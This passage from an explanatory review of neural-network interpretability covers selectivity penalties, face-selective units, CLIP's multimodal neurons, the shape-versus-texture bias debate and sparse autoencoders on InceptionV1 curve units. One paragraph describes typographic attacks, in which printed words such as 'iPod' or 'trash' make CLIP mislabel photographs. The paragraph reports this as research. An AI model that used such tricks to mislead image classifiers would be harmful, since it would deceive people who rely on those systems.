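Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A positive α rewards class selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

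They trained an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With α = 0, the average selectivity was 0.35 and the accuracy 51.57%. With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Even at α = −3, with selectivity down to 0.12, the network was as accurate as the ordinary one. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, down to about 25% at α = 5. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

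The networks might have kept their selectivity by moving it from single units to mixtures of units, which the penalty does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the mixtures with the highest class selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the most selective mixtures they found were about equally selective at every penalty strength. Object detectors are most common in those layers, so the experiment is least informative about these units.

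The penalty also targets selectivity for classes, so it would only moderately penalise the lamp detector in the ten-room example. The experiment therefore shows that a network can classify well without strongly class-selective units, but not that it can classify well without object detectors, or that ordinary networks don't use the selective units they develop.

Selectivity may matter more during training than after it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective units are important for learning in the first few passes through the data. If so, some selective units in a trained network may have been important early on but matter less now.

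Recent ablation results from other kinds of network are mixed. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that in an audio model, removing units specific to a class affected that class more than removing random units did, but recognition of country and pop music improved. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the most face-selective units impaired recognition of faces.

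*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons in an image-reconstruction network that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of image noise. Although their responses tracked the noise closely, restoring only those neurons did not improve the reconstruction, so selectivity was a poor guide in this case.

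## Units for faces and people

Scene networks develop object detectors without object labels, but people still had to label every training photograph by scene type. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) used no labels in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They trained a network on still frames from YouTube videos and found single units that responded to human faces, human bodies and cats' faces. The work became known as the "cat neuron" paper, although its face unit was more accurate than its cat unit. Researchers have since reported face-selective units even in networks with random weights, which makes it harder to say how much of this selectivity comes from learning.

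### A face unit from unlabelled video

Le and colleagues took one frame of 200×200 pixels from each of 10 million videos. Their network had a billion weights and nine layers, arranged as three identical stages of filtering, pooling and contrast normalisation. Like the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field, each stage learned to rebuild its input from a sparse code, but the penalty applied to pools of filters instead of single ones. Each stage minimised

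$$\sum_i\Big(\big\|W_2W_1^{T}x^{(i)}-x^{(i)}\big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j\big(W_1^{T}x^{(i)}\big)^2}\Big)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is an input, $W_1$ holds the filters, $W_2$ rebuilds the input from their outputs, $H_j$ adds up the squared outputs in pool *j*, and λ and ε are constants. Suppose that two filters have outputs of 3 and 4. If ε is close to zero, they cost √(9 + 16) = 5 in the same pool and 3 + 4 = 7 in separate pools. Training therefore favours pools of filters that respond together, which makes the pooled output more tolerant of small changes in the image.

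Each filter covered a small patch, but every position had its own weights, so the network was not strictly convolutional and a unit here is one filter at one place. Le and colleagues tested the face unit with shifted and rescaled images of ten faces, and with photographs of heads turned to different angles. The unit continued to respond over a range of positions, sizes and angles, and shared weights cannot explain this tolerance.

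To find the face unit, they used 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random ImageNet photographs. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from the other images. The table compares the best unit with several alternatives.

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
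| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training on frames without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

Choosing the unit and its threshold on the test images inflates the score, but probably not by much, because the same procedure added only about two percentage points in the network with random weights. The result from training on frames without faces is the most informative, since it suggests that the network had to be trained on faces for the unit to outperform a simple template. The best unit was still wrong on about 6,800 images, roughly half as many as a detector that always answers "no face". The faces also came from a different collection than the other photographs, so differences in framing may have helped the unit tell them apart.

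The best cat unit reached 74.8% accuracy and the best body unit 76.7%, on test sets with the same share of positive examples. Optimised pictures for the three units resembled a face, a cat's face and a human body. Pretraining on unlabelled images also raised the network's accuracy on about 22,000 ImageNet categories from 13.6% to 15.8%. That gain came from the features as a whole, and Le and colleagues did not silence the face unit to measure its contribution.

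### Silencing face units

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognise both faces and objects. They silenced the units that mattered most to one task and measured the effect on both. The networks used largely different units for the two tasks, although nothing in their design required it. Other categories separated to varying degrees. The networks were trained with labels for individual people, so the study does not show whether face units develop without such labels.

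Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, tested this with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without their category labels. The training method, Barlow Twins, gives the network two distorted copies of each photograph. It rewards the network for producing similar outputs for both copies while keeping the numbers in the output uncorrelated with each other, so the network learns to tell photographs apart.

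Prince and colleagues used a test from brain imaging to find selective units. They showed the network grey images of faces, bodies, scenes, objects, written words and scrambled patterns. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and deeper layers tended to have a larger share of them. The units showed the same preferences on a separate set of colour images.

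Prince and colleagues then silenced all the face-selective units and measured top-5 accuracy for each ImageNet class, using a simple classifier trained on the network's output. They used half of the photographs to identify the ten worst-affected classes and the other half to measure the drop in accuracy, which averaged 53.2 percentage points. Silencing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on those classes by 2.4 points. Silencing equally large random groups did not concentrate the losses in particular classes.

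ImageNet has no class for human faces, and the worst-affected classes were mainly dog breeds, along with objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. "Face-selective" may therefore be too narrow a description. The only objects in the images used to find the units were cars and guitars, so a unit that responds to any head with two eyes, including a dog's, would also have been labelled face-selective. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) report that networks trained on both faces and objects also respond in a human-like way to objects that resemble faces.

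Prince and colleagues also tested whether selective units in different layers are connected. When they silenced only the face-selective units in the first five layers, responses in the sixth fell much more for faces than for other images. This is better evidence of a hierarchy than a count of units in each layer, because it shows that later responses to faces depend on the earlier units. The experiment does not show which parts of a face those earlier units detect, or how the network arranges them.

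The units resemble brain regions in more than the categories they respond to. Combinations of the face-selective units predicted activity in one of the brain's face regions with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to recognise people. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, found that face- and scene-selective units in networks trained without labels reproduced most of the tested effects from the matching brain regions.

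### Face-selective units without any training

Training may not be necessary for a unit to prefer faces. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and compared its responses to faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 units responded significantly more to faces than to any other category. These units were, on average, about as selective as face cells in monkeys. A simple classifier that used only face-selective units detected faces almost as well as one that used the whole layer.

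Baek and colleagues counted every position of every filter as a separate unit, so the layer has 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units, and the 250 face-preferring units are about 0.6% of the total. That is still more than chance would produce. If the categories made no difference, about 22 units would prefer faces to any given other category by chance at their significance level, and fewer would prefer faces to all five. However, positions that share a filter often had different preferences, whereas a filter that detected faces would respond to them at any position. These results are therefore not evidence that whole channels detect faces.

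Scrambled faces produced much weaker responses, so the units were not responding only to skin texture or isolated features. This selectivity was not unique to faces. Among the untrained units that the researchers analysed in detail, 772 were selective for horns, 465 for faces and 7 for hands. In a wider test, they found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Classes whose images formed a tight, distinct cluster in the layer's responses had more of these units. A face has a fairly simple layout that varies little between photographs, so some random combinations of filters will respond to it more than to other things.

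Prince and colleagues tested an untrained AlexNet and found weaker effects. In the first layer after the convolutional ones, 14.6% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training, and their selectivity was about half as strong. Most importantly, the preferences did not carry over to the colour images, whereas Baek and colleagues had reported that the preferences they found carried over to new faces. This may be because Baek and colleagues introduced new images only of faces, while Prince and colleagues replaced the images of every category. A unit that responds to some simple pattern of light and dark could keep its preference when only the face images change but lose it when all the images do.

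The two groups also disagree about the effect of training. When Baek and colleagues trained their network on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the average selectivity of its face units fell below the untrained level. Selectivity rose only when they added a class of faces. Even then, the network had fewer face-selective units than before training, which suggests that training sharpened some preferences and removed others.

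Random networks also undermine a common argument for the feature hierarchy, because selectivity can increase with depth without any learning. In the untrained AlexNet, the share of face-selective units rose from 0.008% in the first convolutional layer to 0.58% in the fifth. A rising count of object detectors, like the one from Network Dissection, is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned to build objects from parts, unless the count is much lower with random weights. Accuracy separates trained units from untrained ones more clearly. In the network of Le and colleagues, the best untrained unit was barely more accurate than always answering "no face", while the best trained unit beat that baseline by 17 points.

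### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a name

In 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported units that group images of the same person or character even when the images look nothing alike, whereas a face detector groups images that look alike. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, which learns to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and the image network in the versions they studied is a convolutional ResNet.

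Unit 244 in one of CLIP's last layers responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to images of the word "spider". A unit in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Goh and colleagues call CLIP's units multimodal because they respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and text, although the image network receives all of these, including the text, as images.

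*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* applies the labelling method used for curve unit 379 to a Donald Trump unit, sorting about 650 images from across the unit's full activation range by subject. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. Images of associates such as Mike Pence activated the unit more weakly, and some unrelated subjects, such as musicians and video games, produced negative activations.

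As with the curve unit, sorting images by response measures precision but gives little information about recall. Goh and colleagues therefore also searched the internet for photographs of well-known people speaking at a microphone and measured the unit's typical response to each person. Trump produced the strongest response, followed by people close to him. This tests whether the unit responds to ordinary photographs of Trump, though image searches tend to return clear, typical pictures.

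### The comparison with concept cells

Goh and colleagues compared these units with cells that Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues had found in the brains of eight people with epilepsy and described in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). Doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of the patients' seizures. The researchers used them to record from the medial temporal lobe, an area important for memory, while the patients looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and landmarks.

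Of 993 recorded units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Some units were single cells, and others were small groups of cells that the electrode could not separate. Of the 132, 51 had an invariant response, meaning that it distinguished different pictures of one person or thing from the rest better than it distinguished any of 99 random sets of pictures. One cell responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both pictures of a person or thing and the corresponding written name.

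One group of cells responded to the Sydney Opera House, its name, and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient believed the building was.

Cells like these were later called concept cells, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each one represents a single person. Some responded to two people, and the patients saw pictures of only a tiny fraction of the things they knew. If a cell responded to only one thing, that thing was unlikely to be among the roughly 90 pictures shown in half an hour. Each cell therefore probably responds to several things, most of which were not in the pictures.

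Like the cells in the medial temporal lobe, CLIP's units respond to photographs, drawings and names, and also to related subjects. But their role may be different. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can usually still perceive images normally, and suggest that the cells help form memories. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues argue that such cells carry little information about how a person looks or sounds. CLIP's units, by contrast, are part of the network that analyses the image, and they contribute to its choice of caption. The units and cells therefore resemble each other in what activates them, but this is not evidence that they form or work in the same way.

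### What captions add

Training on ImageNet labels does little to make a network connect a photograph of Spider-Man with his name. Each label is one of 1,000 numbers, and training treats every pair of different labels as equally unrelated. But captions of a photograph, a comic and a film poster may all contain his name. Captions of news photographs also often depend on who is speaking, so recognising public figures helps CLIP match the photographs to their captions.

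Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives to an image and a caption as

$$\text{score}=\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the outputs of the image units, $x_{\text{text}}$ is the text network's code for the caption, and *W* is a table of weights. For a given caption, $Wx_{\text{text}}$ assigns one weight to each image unit. If a caption about Spider-Man gives unit 244 a weight of 1, any image that raises the unit's output to 3 adds 3 to the top of the fraction, whether it is a photograph, a drawing or a word.

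Three separate units, one for each kind of image, could produce the same score if each had a weight of 1. Captions therefore explain why CLIP treats the three kinds of image alike, but not why a single unit responds to all of them. Combining the three units into one may save units, as in superposition. Goh and colleagues found similar units in an earlier version of the model that learned to write captions instead of matching them to images, so the exact training objective seems less important than the text. They could not rule out that older image networks also contain such units. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, 2023) reports multimodal units in transformers trained only on text before they received images.

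Written words can also override the rest of the image. When Goh and colleagues printed "iPod" eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP labelled it an iPod with 95.5% probability. They chose some of the words by examining units. One unit responded to waste containers and to the word "trash", so they printed "trash" over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing about 7.6% of the pixels. CLIP then labelled 95.4% of them "waste container". Examining the unit had led them to an effective word, which is good evidence that its response to text is relevant to the label. But they did not silence the unit, and the word could have affected many others too.

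Researchers tested individual units more directly by artificially raising their outputs while the network processed a blank image. Raising the main unit for each of several emotions increased the score of the matching emotion word. These experiments concern how CLIP uses its last image units and do not show how earlier layers combine a costume, a drawing style and a set of letters into one response.

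### Units with mixed meanings

CLIP represents most people with combinations of units rather than a unit of their own. Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every version they examined. They also inspected 50 units from the last convolutional layer of the image networks and judged 76% to be interpretable, 18% to be polysemantic with recognisable parts, and 6% to be uninterpretable. With a sample this size, the true share of interpretable units could be between 64% and 88%.

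The images that activate a unit most strongly can also be a poor guide to what usually activates it. One unit responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", flags and the names of African countries. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images from across its activation range and found that its moderate responses, which are far more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. Unit 379 still responded to curves at lower activations, though poorer ones, whereas this unit responded to a different kind of evidence. A label based only on the strongest images would omit the association with ethnicity, which could bias how CLIP scores captions.

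Some of CLIP's polysemantic units respond to subjects that seem connected by the spelling of their names. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined" and suggest that the network may have confused the words early in training, then learned to recognise other images related to each of them. They have not ruled out coincidence. If they are right, some units combine unrelated subjects because their names look alike, which a network trained only on image labels would be unlikely to learn.

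## Whole shapes or patches of texture?

Experiments from 2018 and 2019 suggested that networks trained on ImageNet rely mostly on texture and other small details, although the usual account of the feature hierarchy implies that they recognise objects by shape. If the experiments are right, many supposed object detectors may be texture detectors. For example, a unit that responds to photographs of dog heads might detect only their fur, as one unit in mixed4a of InceptionV1 seemed to do.

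### Silhouettes and scrambled parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. The network gave the shape label a higher probability than the texture label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

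The network did better with black silhouettes, which had no conflicting surface texture. Its five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 20 of the 40 silhouettes. This fell to seven when the same silhouettes were white on black, and to two for a different set of 40 outline drawings, which people recognised easily.

To find out which features of the black silhouettes the network used, Baker and colleagues took six that it had classified correctly and rearranged their parts. The network still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students who saw each image for one second identified 23% of the scrambled silhouettes and 97% of a set of intact ones. When the researchers then restored the original shapes but gave them jagged edges, the network failed, while people had no difficulty.

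Baker and colleagues concluded that the network uses local shape, such as the curve of a short stretch of outline, but has no access to the shape of the whole object. The test used only six silhouettes, which look very different from the training photographs. But a network that relied on whole shapes should not have done better on the scrambled versions than on the jagged ones.

### Images with conflicting cues

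Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, wanted more natural images that still separated shape from texture. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image while matching the texture of another. Texture here means the same table of channel products used in the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*. They combined 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Four networks had classified all the original photographs correctly.

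People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same images. The usual summary of such a test is the shape bias,

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts the answers that match the shape and $n_t$ those that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. The table gives the 2018 results.

| Observer | Shape bias |
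|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these restyled images had a shape bias of 81%. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs without having trained on any, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the restyled ones. The same architecture can therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, and training on ordinary photographs does not require it to use shape.

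### Classifying with small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot use whole shapes at all. Their BagNets are ResNet-50s in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters, which limits the receptive field to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network computes a list of 2,048 features *f*(*p*) for each patch *p*, and the score for class *c* is an average over all *P* patches:

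$$S_c=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}w_c\cdot f(p)$$

where $w_c$ holds the weights for the class. If one patch with a beak adds 6 to the sum for "flamingo" and three background patches add nothing, the score is 1.5, wherever the beak lies. A picture of five loose wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

With 33-pixel patches, the correct label was in the top five for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Small patches therefore contain enough information for most of the task, but some of this information is small shapes rather than texture. The patches with the most evidence for "flamingo" showed beaks, and those for "tench", a large fish, often showed the fingers of the person holding it up.

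Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with ordinary networks directly, because a BagNet's accuracy does not prove that ordinary networks work the same way. VGG-16 classified 90.1% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 79.4% after a program had scrambled their layout but kept their texture. In another test, they covered several patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the evidence lost by covering all the patches equals the sum of the separate losses if the patches are far enough apart. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper networks. A sum over small patches therefore describes VGG-16 fairly well, but later networks less well.

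### The effect of training

Most ImageNet training uses random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A small crop of a dog may contain fur but no outline, so fur becomes the more reliable cue. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) replaced random crops with central ones, which raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 28.4%. In a separate series of tests, they kept random crops but made them larger, changed the colours of the photographs, added blur and noise, and trained for longer. The shape bias reached 62.2%, though accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

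They also trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Replacing convolution with a form of attention made little difference to the shape bias of a network trained on ImageNet. The bias seems to depend more on the photographs, and on how they are presented during training, than on convolution.

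### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to the test itself. The texture images also contain colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covers a larger area than the shape. The people in the 2018 study also answered by clicking on icons that showed the shapes of the categories.

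They instead weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They tested the networks and 20 people on 800 photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces, and reduced texture with a bilateral filter. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| Observer | Shuffled 3×3 grid | Shuffled 6×6 grid | Reduced texture | No colour |
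|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues interpret the second column as disrupting local shape and conclude that older networks rely on local shape more than on texture. But the comparison is uneven, because by their own measures almost the same filter left about 52% of the texture in a photograph, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The shuffle also creates seams. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so each piece is about 37 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel patch fits inside one piece at only about 2% of its possible positions (5 × 5 of 37 × 37). Even a BagNet, which ignores how patches are arranged, would therefore process mostly patches that cross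 seams.

The experiment shows that ResNet-50 can manage with much less texture than usual. It gives little information about whole shapes, because people also did well with the 3×3 grid, whose pieces are large enough to contain recognisable parts. The scrambled silhouettes are still better evidence about whole shapes. The 2018 and 2025 studies differ on whether the local details are textures or small shapes, but neither finds that older networks depend much on the shape of the whole object.

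### Visual anagrams

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) kept the local details constant and changed only their arrangement. They used a diffusion model to make pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal, and a network scores only if it labels both images in a pair correctly. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81 on average. A network whose output didn't depend on the arrangement would give both images the same label and score zero.

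| Network | Pairs correct |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1–6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17% |
| Vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels | 24% |
| DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels | 61% |
| EVA-CLIP, a transformer trained with captions | 78% |

The BagNets' near-zero scores suggest that the seams between pieces do not reveal the correct answer. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, since the images look like paintings and a network might just be poor at recognising painted animals.

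Doshi and colleagues also compared the layers of two networks. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, two images made of the same pieces produced more similar responses than two images of the same animal made of different pieces. In the later layers, the two images of the same animal produced the more similar responses. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces remained more similar through the last layer. Some networks therefore move from parts to wholes with depth, but this ResNet-50 does not seem to.

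These results also cast doubt on shape bias as a measure. Training on restyled images greatly increased the shape bias of the networks that Doshi and colleagues tested but barely changed their anagram scores. Removing the background texture from the conflicting images increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as restyled training did, which supports Burgert and colleagues' objection about area. A network can become more "shape-biased" by using texture less, without getting better at recognising shapes.

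### Where newer models stand

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, February 2026) reports a shape bias of 96% for people. A 2023 vision transformer with 22 billion weights scores 87%, and a large model from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scores 60%. Imagen, a 2022 image generator that researchers adapted to classify images, reaches 99%. All three models score far above the networks of 2018, but they are older than the multimodal systems in wide use at the end of 2026.

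Imagen first shrinks its input to 64×64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues suspected that this explained Imagen's score, so they blurred the images before giving them to the OpenCLIP model. The model's shape bias rose from 60% to 96% without retraining. A ResNet-101 reached 80% in the same way.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) also points out that a network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. The test considers only 16 categories. When networks trained on ImageNet could choose from all 1,000 labels, they identified the shape in only 4% of the conflicting images and the texture in 21%.

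Kim and colleagues made new images that show shape and texture separately, and scored networks on each by averaging 1/rank, where rank is the correct label's position in the network's list. Texture accounted for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the older test. Every OpenCLIP and DINOv2 model they tested favoured shape. But the new test never puts the two cues in conflict, so it measures how well a network recognises each one, not which it would follow if they disagreed. Its shapes and textures also come from different classes, which Kim and colleagues chose because people recognise them easily.

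### From the network's answer to a single unit

All of these tests measure the label a network gives, which depends on both the features it detects and how heavily it weights them. Suppose one unit detects the shape of a cat, another detects elephant skin, and both respond with 1 to a cat with elephant skin. If the final layer multiplies the first response by 1 and the second by 2, the label is "elephant" and the network looks completely texture-biased, even though it detected the cat's shape. If blurring the image reduces the skin unit's response to 0.4, the elephant score falls to 0.8 and the label becomes "cat", with every weight unchanged. The blurring experiment with OpenCLIP may have worked in a similar way.

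A network may capture shape while other cues outweigh it, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. Hermann and colleagues tested for hidden information about shape by freezing an AlexNet and training a simple classifier on its last convolutional layer to name the shape in conflicting images. The classifier was right 77.9% of the time, compared with 65.6% for a similar classifier that named the texture. The network's own labels matched the shape in 19.3% of conflicting images. ResNet-50 showed a similar gap, with 66.2% for the classifier and 16.3% for the network. In both networks, the classifier was less accurate when it used later layers.

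The gap is probably somewhat overestimated, because the classifier was trained on conflicting images and the network's own final layers were not. The classifier's success shows that a network can contain much more information about shape than is reflected in the labels it assigns. It does not show that any single unit detects a whole shape, because the classifier could combine many units and use short pieces of outline.

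InceptionV1 shows the same mismatch. Its curve units respond to plain drawn curves, which have no surface texture, yet a network of the same design labelled images by shape rather than texture only 31.2% of the time. A texture bias in the labels is therefore not evidence against the curve units. A high shape bias also would not prove that a dog-head unit detects heads, because the shape information could come from short contours or from other units.

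The better evidence for the dog-head units comes from their weights, but because some connections bypass the two pathways, the weights don't show how much the arrangement of parts matters. Recording a unit's response to a dog with its parts rearranged, and to the outline of a dog filled with another animal's coat, could measure this. A fur detector should respond strongly to the first image and weakly to the second. Ablation would not distinguish a fur detector from a head detector, because silencing either could make the network worse at recognising dogs.

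## Curves beyond single neurons

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b of InceptionV1 leave gaps at some angles, and the double-curve units in the same layer respond to two very different angles. Both facts are easier to explain if the network represents curves with combinations of units, as superposition would allow, than if every unit represents one feature. Since 2024, researchers have searched this layer for such combinations. One study found more than ten curve features, and another found that a single feature covers every angle.

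### How a sparse autoencoder works

At one position in an image, the outputs of a layer's units form a list of numbers, *x*. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is active, and $b$, $w_i$ and $c_i$ are further learned numbers. Training minimises

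$$\Big\|x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

As in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding, the two terms balance the error against a penalty that keeps most features at zero. But an SAE calculates the activations in one step instead of searching for the best ones for each input. The penalty includes the length of each direction because the SAE could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

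To see how an SAE can divide a double-curve unit, suppose unit 1 responds to curves at angles A and B, unit 2 only to A, and unit 3 only to B. A curve at angle A then gives activations (1, 1, 0), and a curve at angle B gives (1, 0, 1). Both sets of features in the table reconstruct these activations exactly.

| Features | Directions | Penalty for either curve, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One for each unit | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
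| One for each curve | (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | √2, about 1.41 |

The penalty favours one feature for each curve, with unit 1 contributing to both.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained SAEs on the first five layers of InceptionV1. She sampled activations at ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring strong activations because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce weak ones. She trained the SAEs for about 500 passes, or 5 billion activations. To save computing time, the SAE for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch, which contains all the layer's known curve units. It had eight features for each of the branch's 96 units, or 768 in total.

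Gorton then tested the SAE on the same kind of drawn curves that the Circuits researchers had used. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to angles in several of the gaps between them. The network therefore carries information about these angles even though no single unit specialises in them.

The double-curve unit 359 divided mainly into three features. Two responded to one curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with higher penalties. As the penalty rose, the strongest response of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features grew.

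One would expect this if the double-curve feature is a leftover, but it is not independent evidence about how the network uses the unit. In the example above, a higher penalty always favours one feature for each curve, even if a later layer treats the two curves as interchangeable, because the SAE receives only one layer's activations.

The SAE split other units in similar ways. Olah and colleagues had been unable to classify unit 44 of conv2d1. The SAE split it into brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabor features. Unit 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary feature and one for fur boundaries, both at the same angle.

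Gorton presents these cases as examples from very early work. She believes they reflect a general trend but does not test this systematically. She does not report what share of the features are interpretable, and she did not silence any features to measure their effect on the network. A comparison with an untrained network would also help, since random weights can produce units that seem selective for faces.

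A later experiment weakened one of her assumptions. When she trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b together, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve features were among the most concentrated, which agrees with the earlier finding that curve units cluster in this branch. But an SAE trained on one branch will miss any part of a feature that lies in the others.

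### One circle or many slices?

An SAE with more features might fill the remaining gaps, but it could also keep dividing the angles more finely. Thomas Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026) that SAEs break up something continuous.

Suppose a layer represents a curve's angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. Two directions are enough to rebuild every point exactly, but most points need both. If the penalty is strong enough to allow only one active feature at a time, the SAE does better with many directions spread around the circle, each covering a slice. With *n* evenly spaced directions, the error is largest for points halfway between two neighbouring directions, where the SAE fails to capture a fraction sin²(180°/*n*) of the squared length.

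| Directions | Width of each slice | Largest unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 50% |
| 10 | 36° | 9.5% |
| 20 | 18° | 2.4% |

The number of "curve features" in this example depends on the size of the SAE and the strength of its penalty, even though the circle is the same in every row.

The Goodfire team's alternative is block sparsity. It groups the directions into blocks and penalises the number of active blocks instead of the number of active directions:

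$$\min_z\;\frac12\Big\|x-\sum_g z_gD_g\Big\|^2+\lambda\,\#\{g:z_g\neq0\}$$

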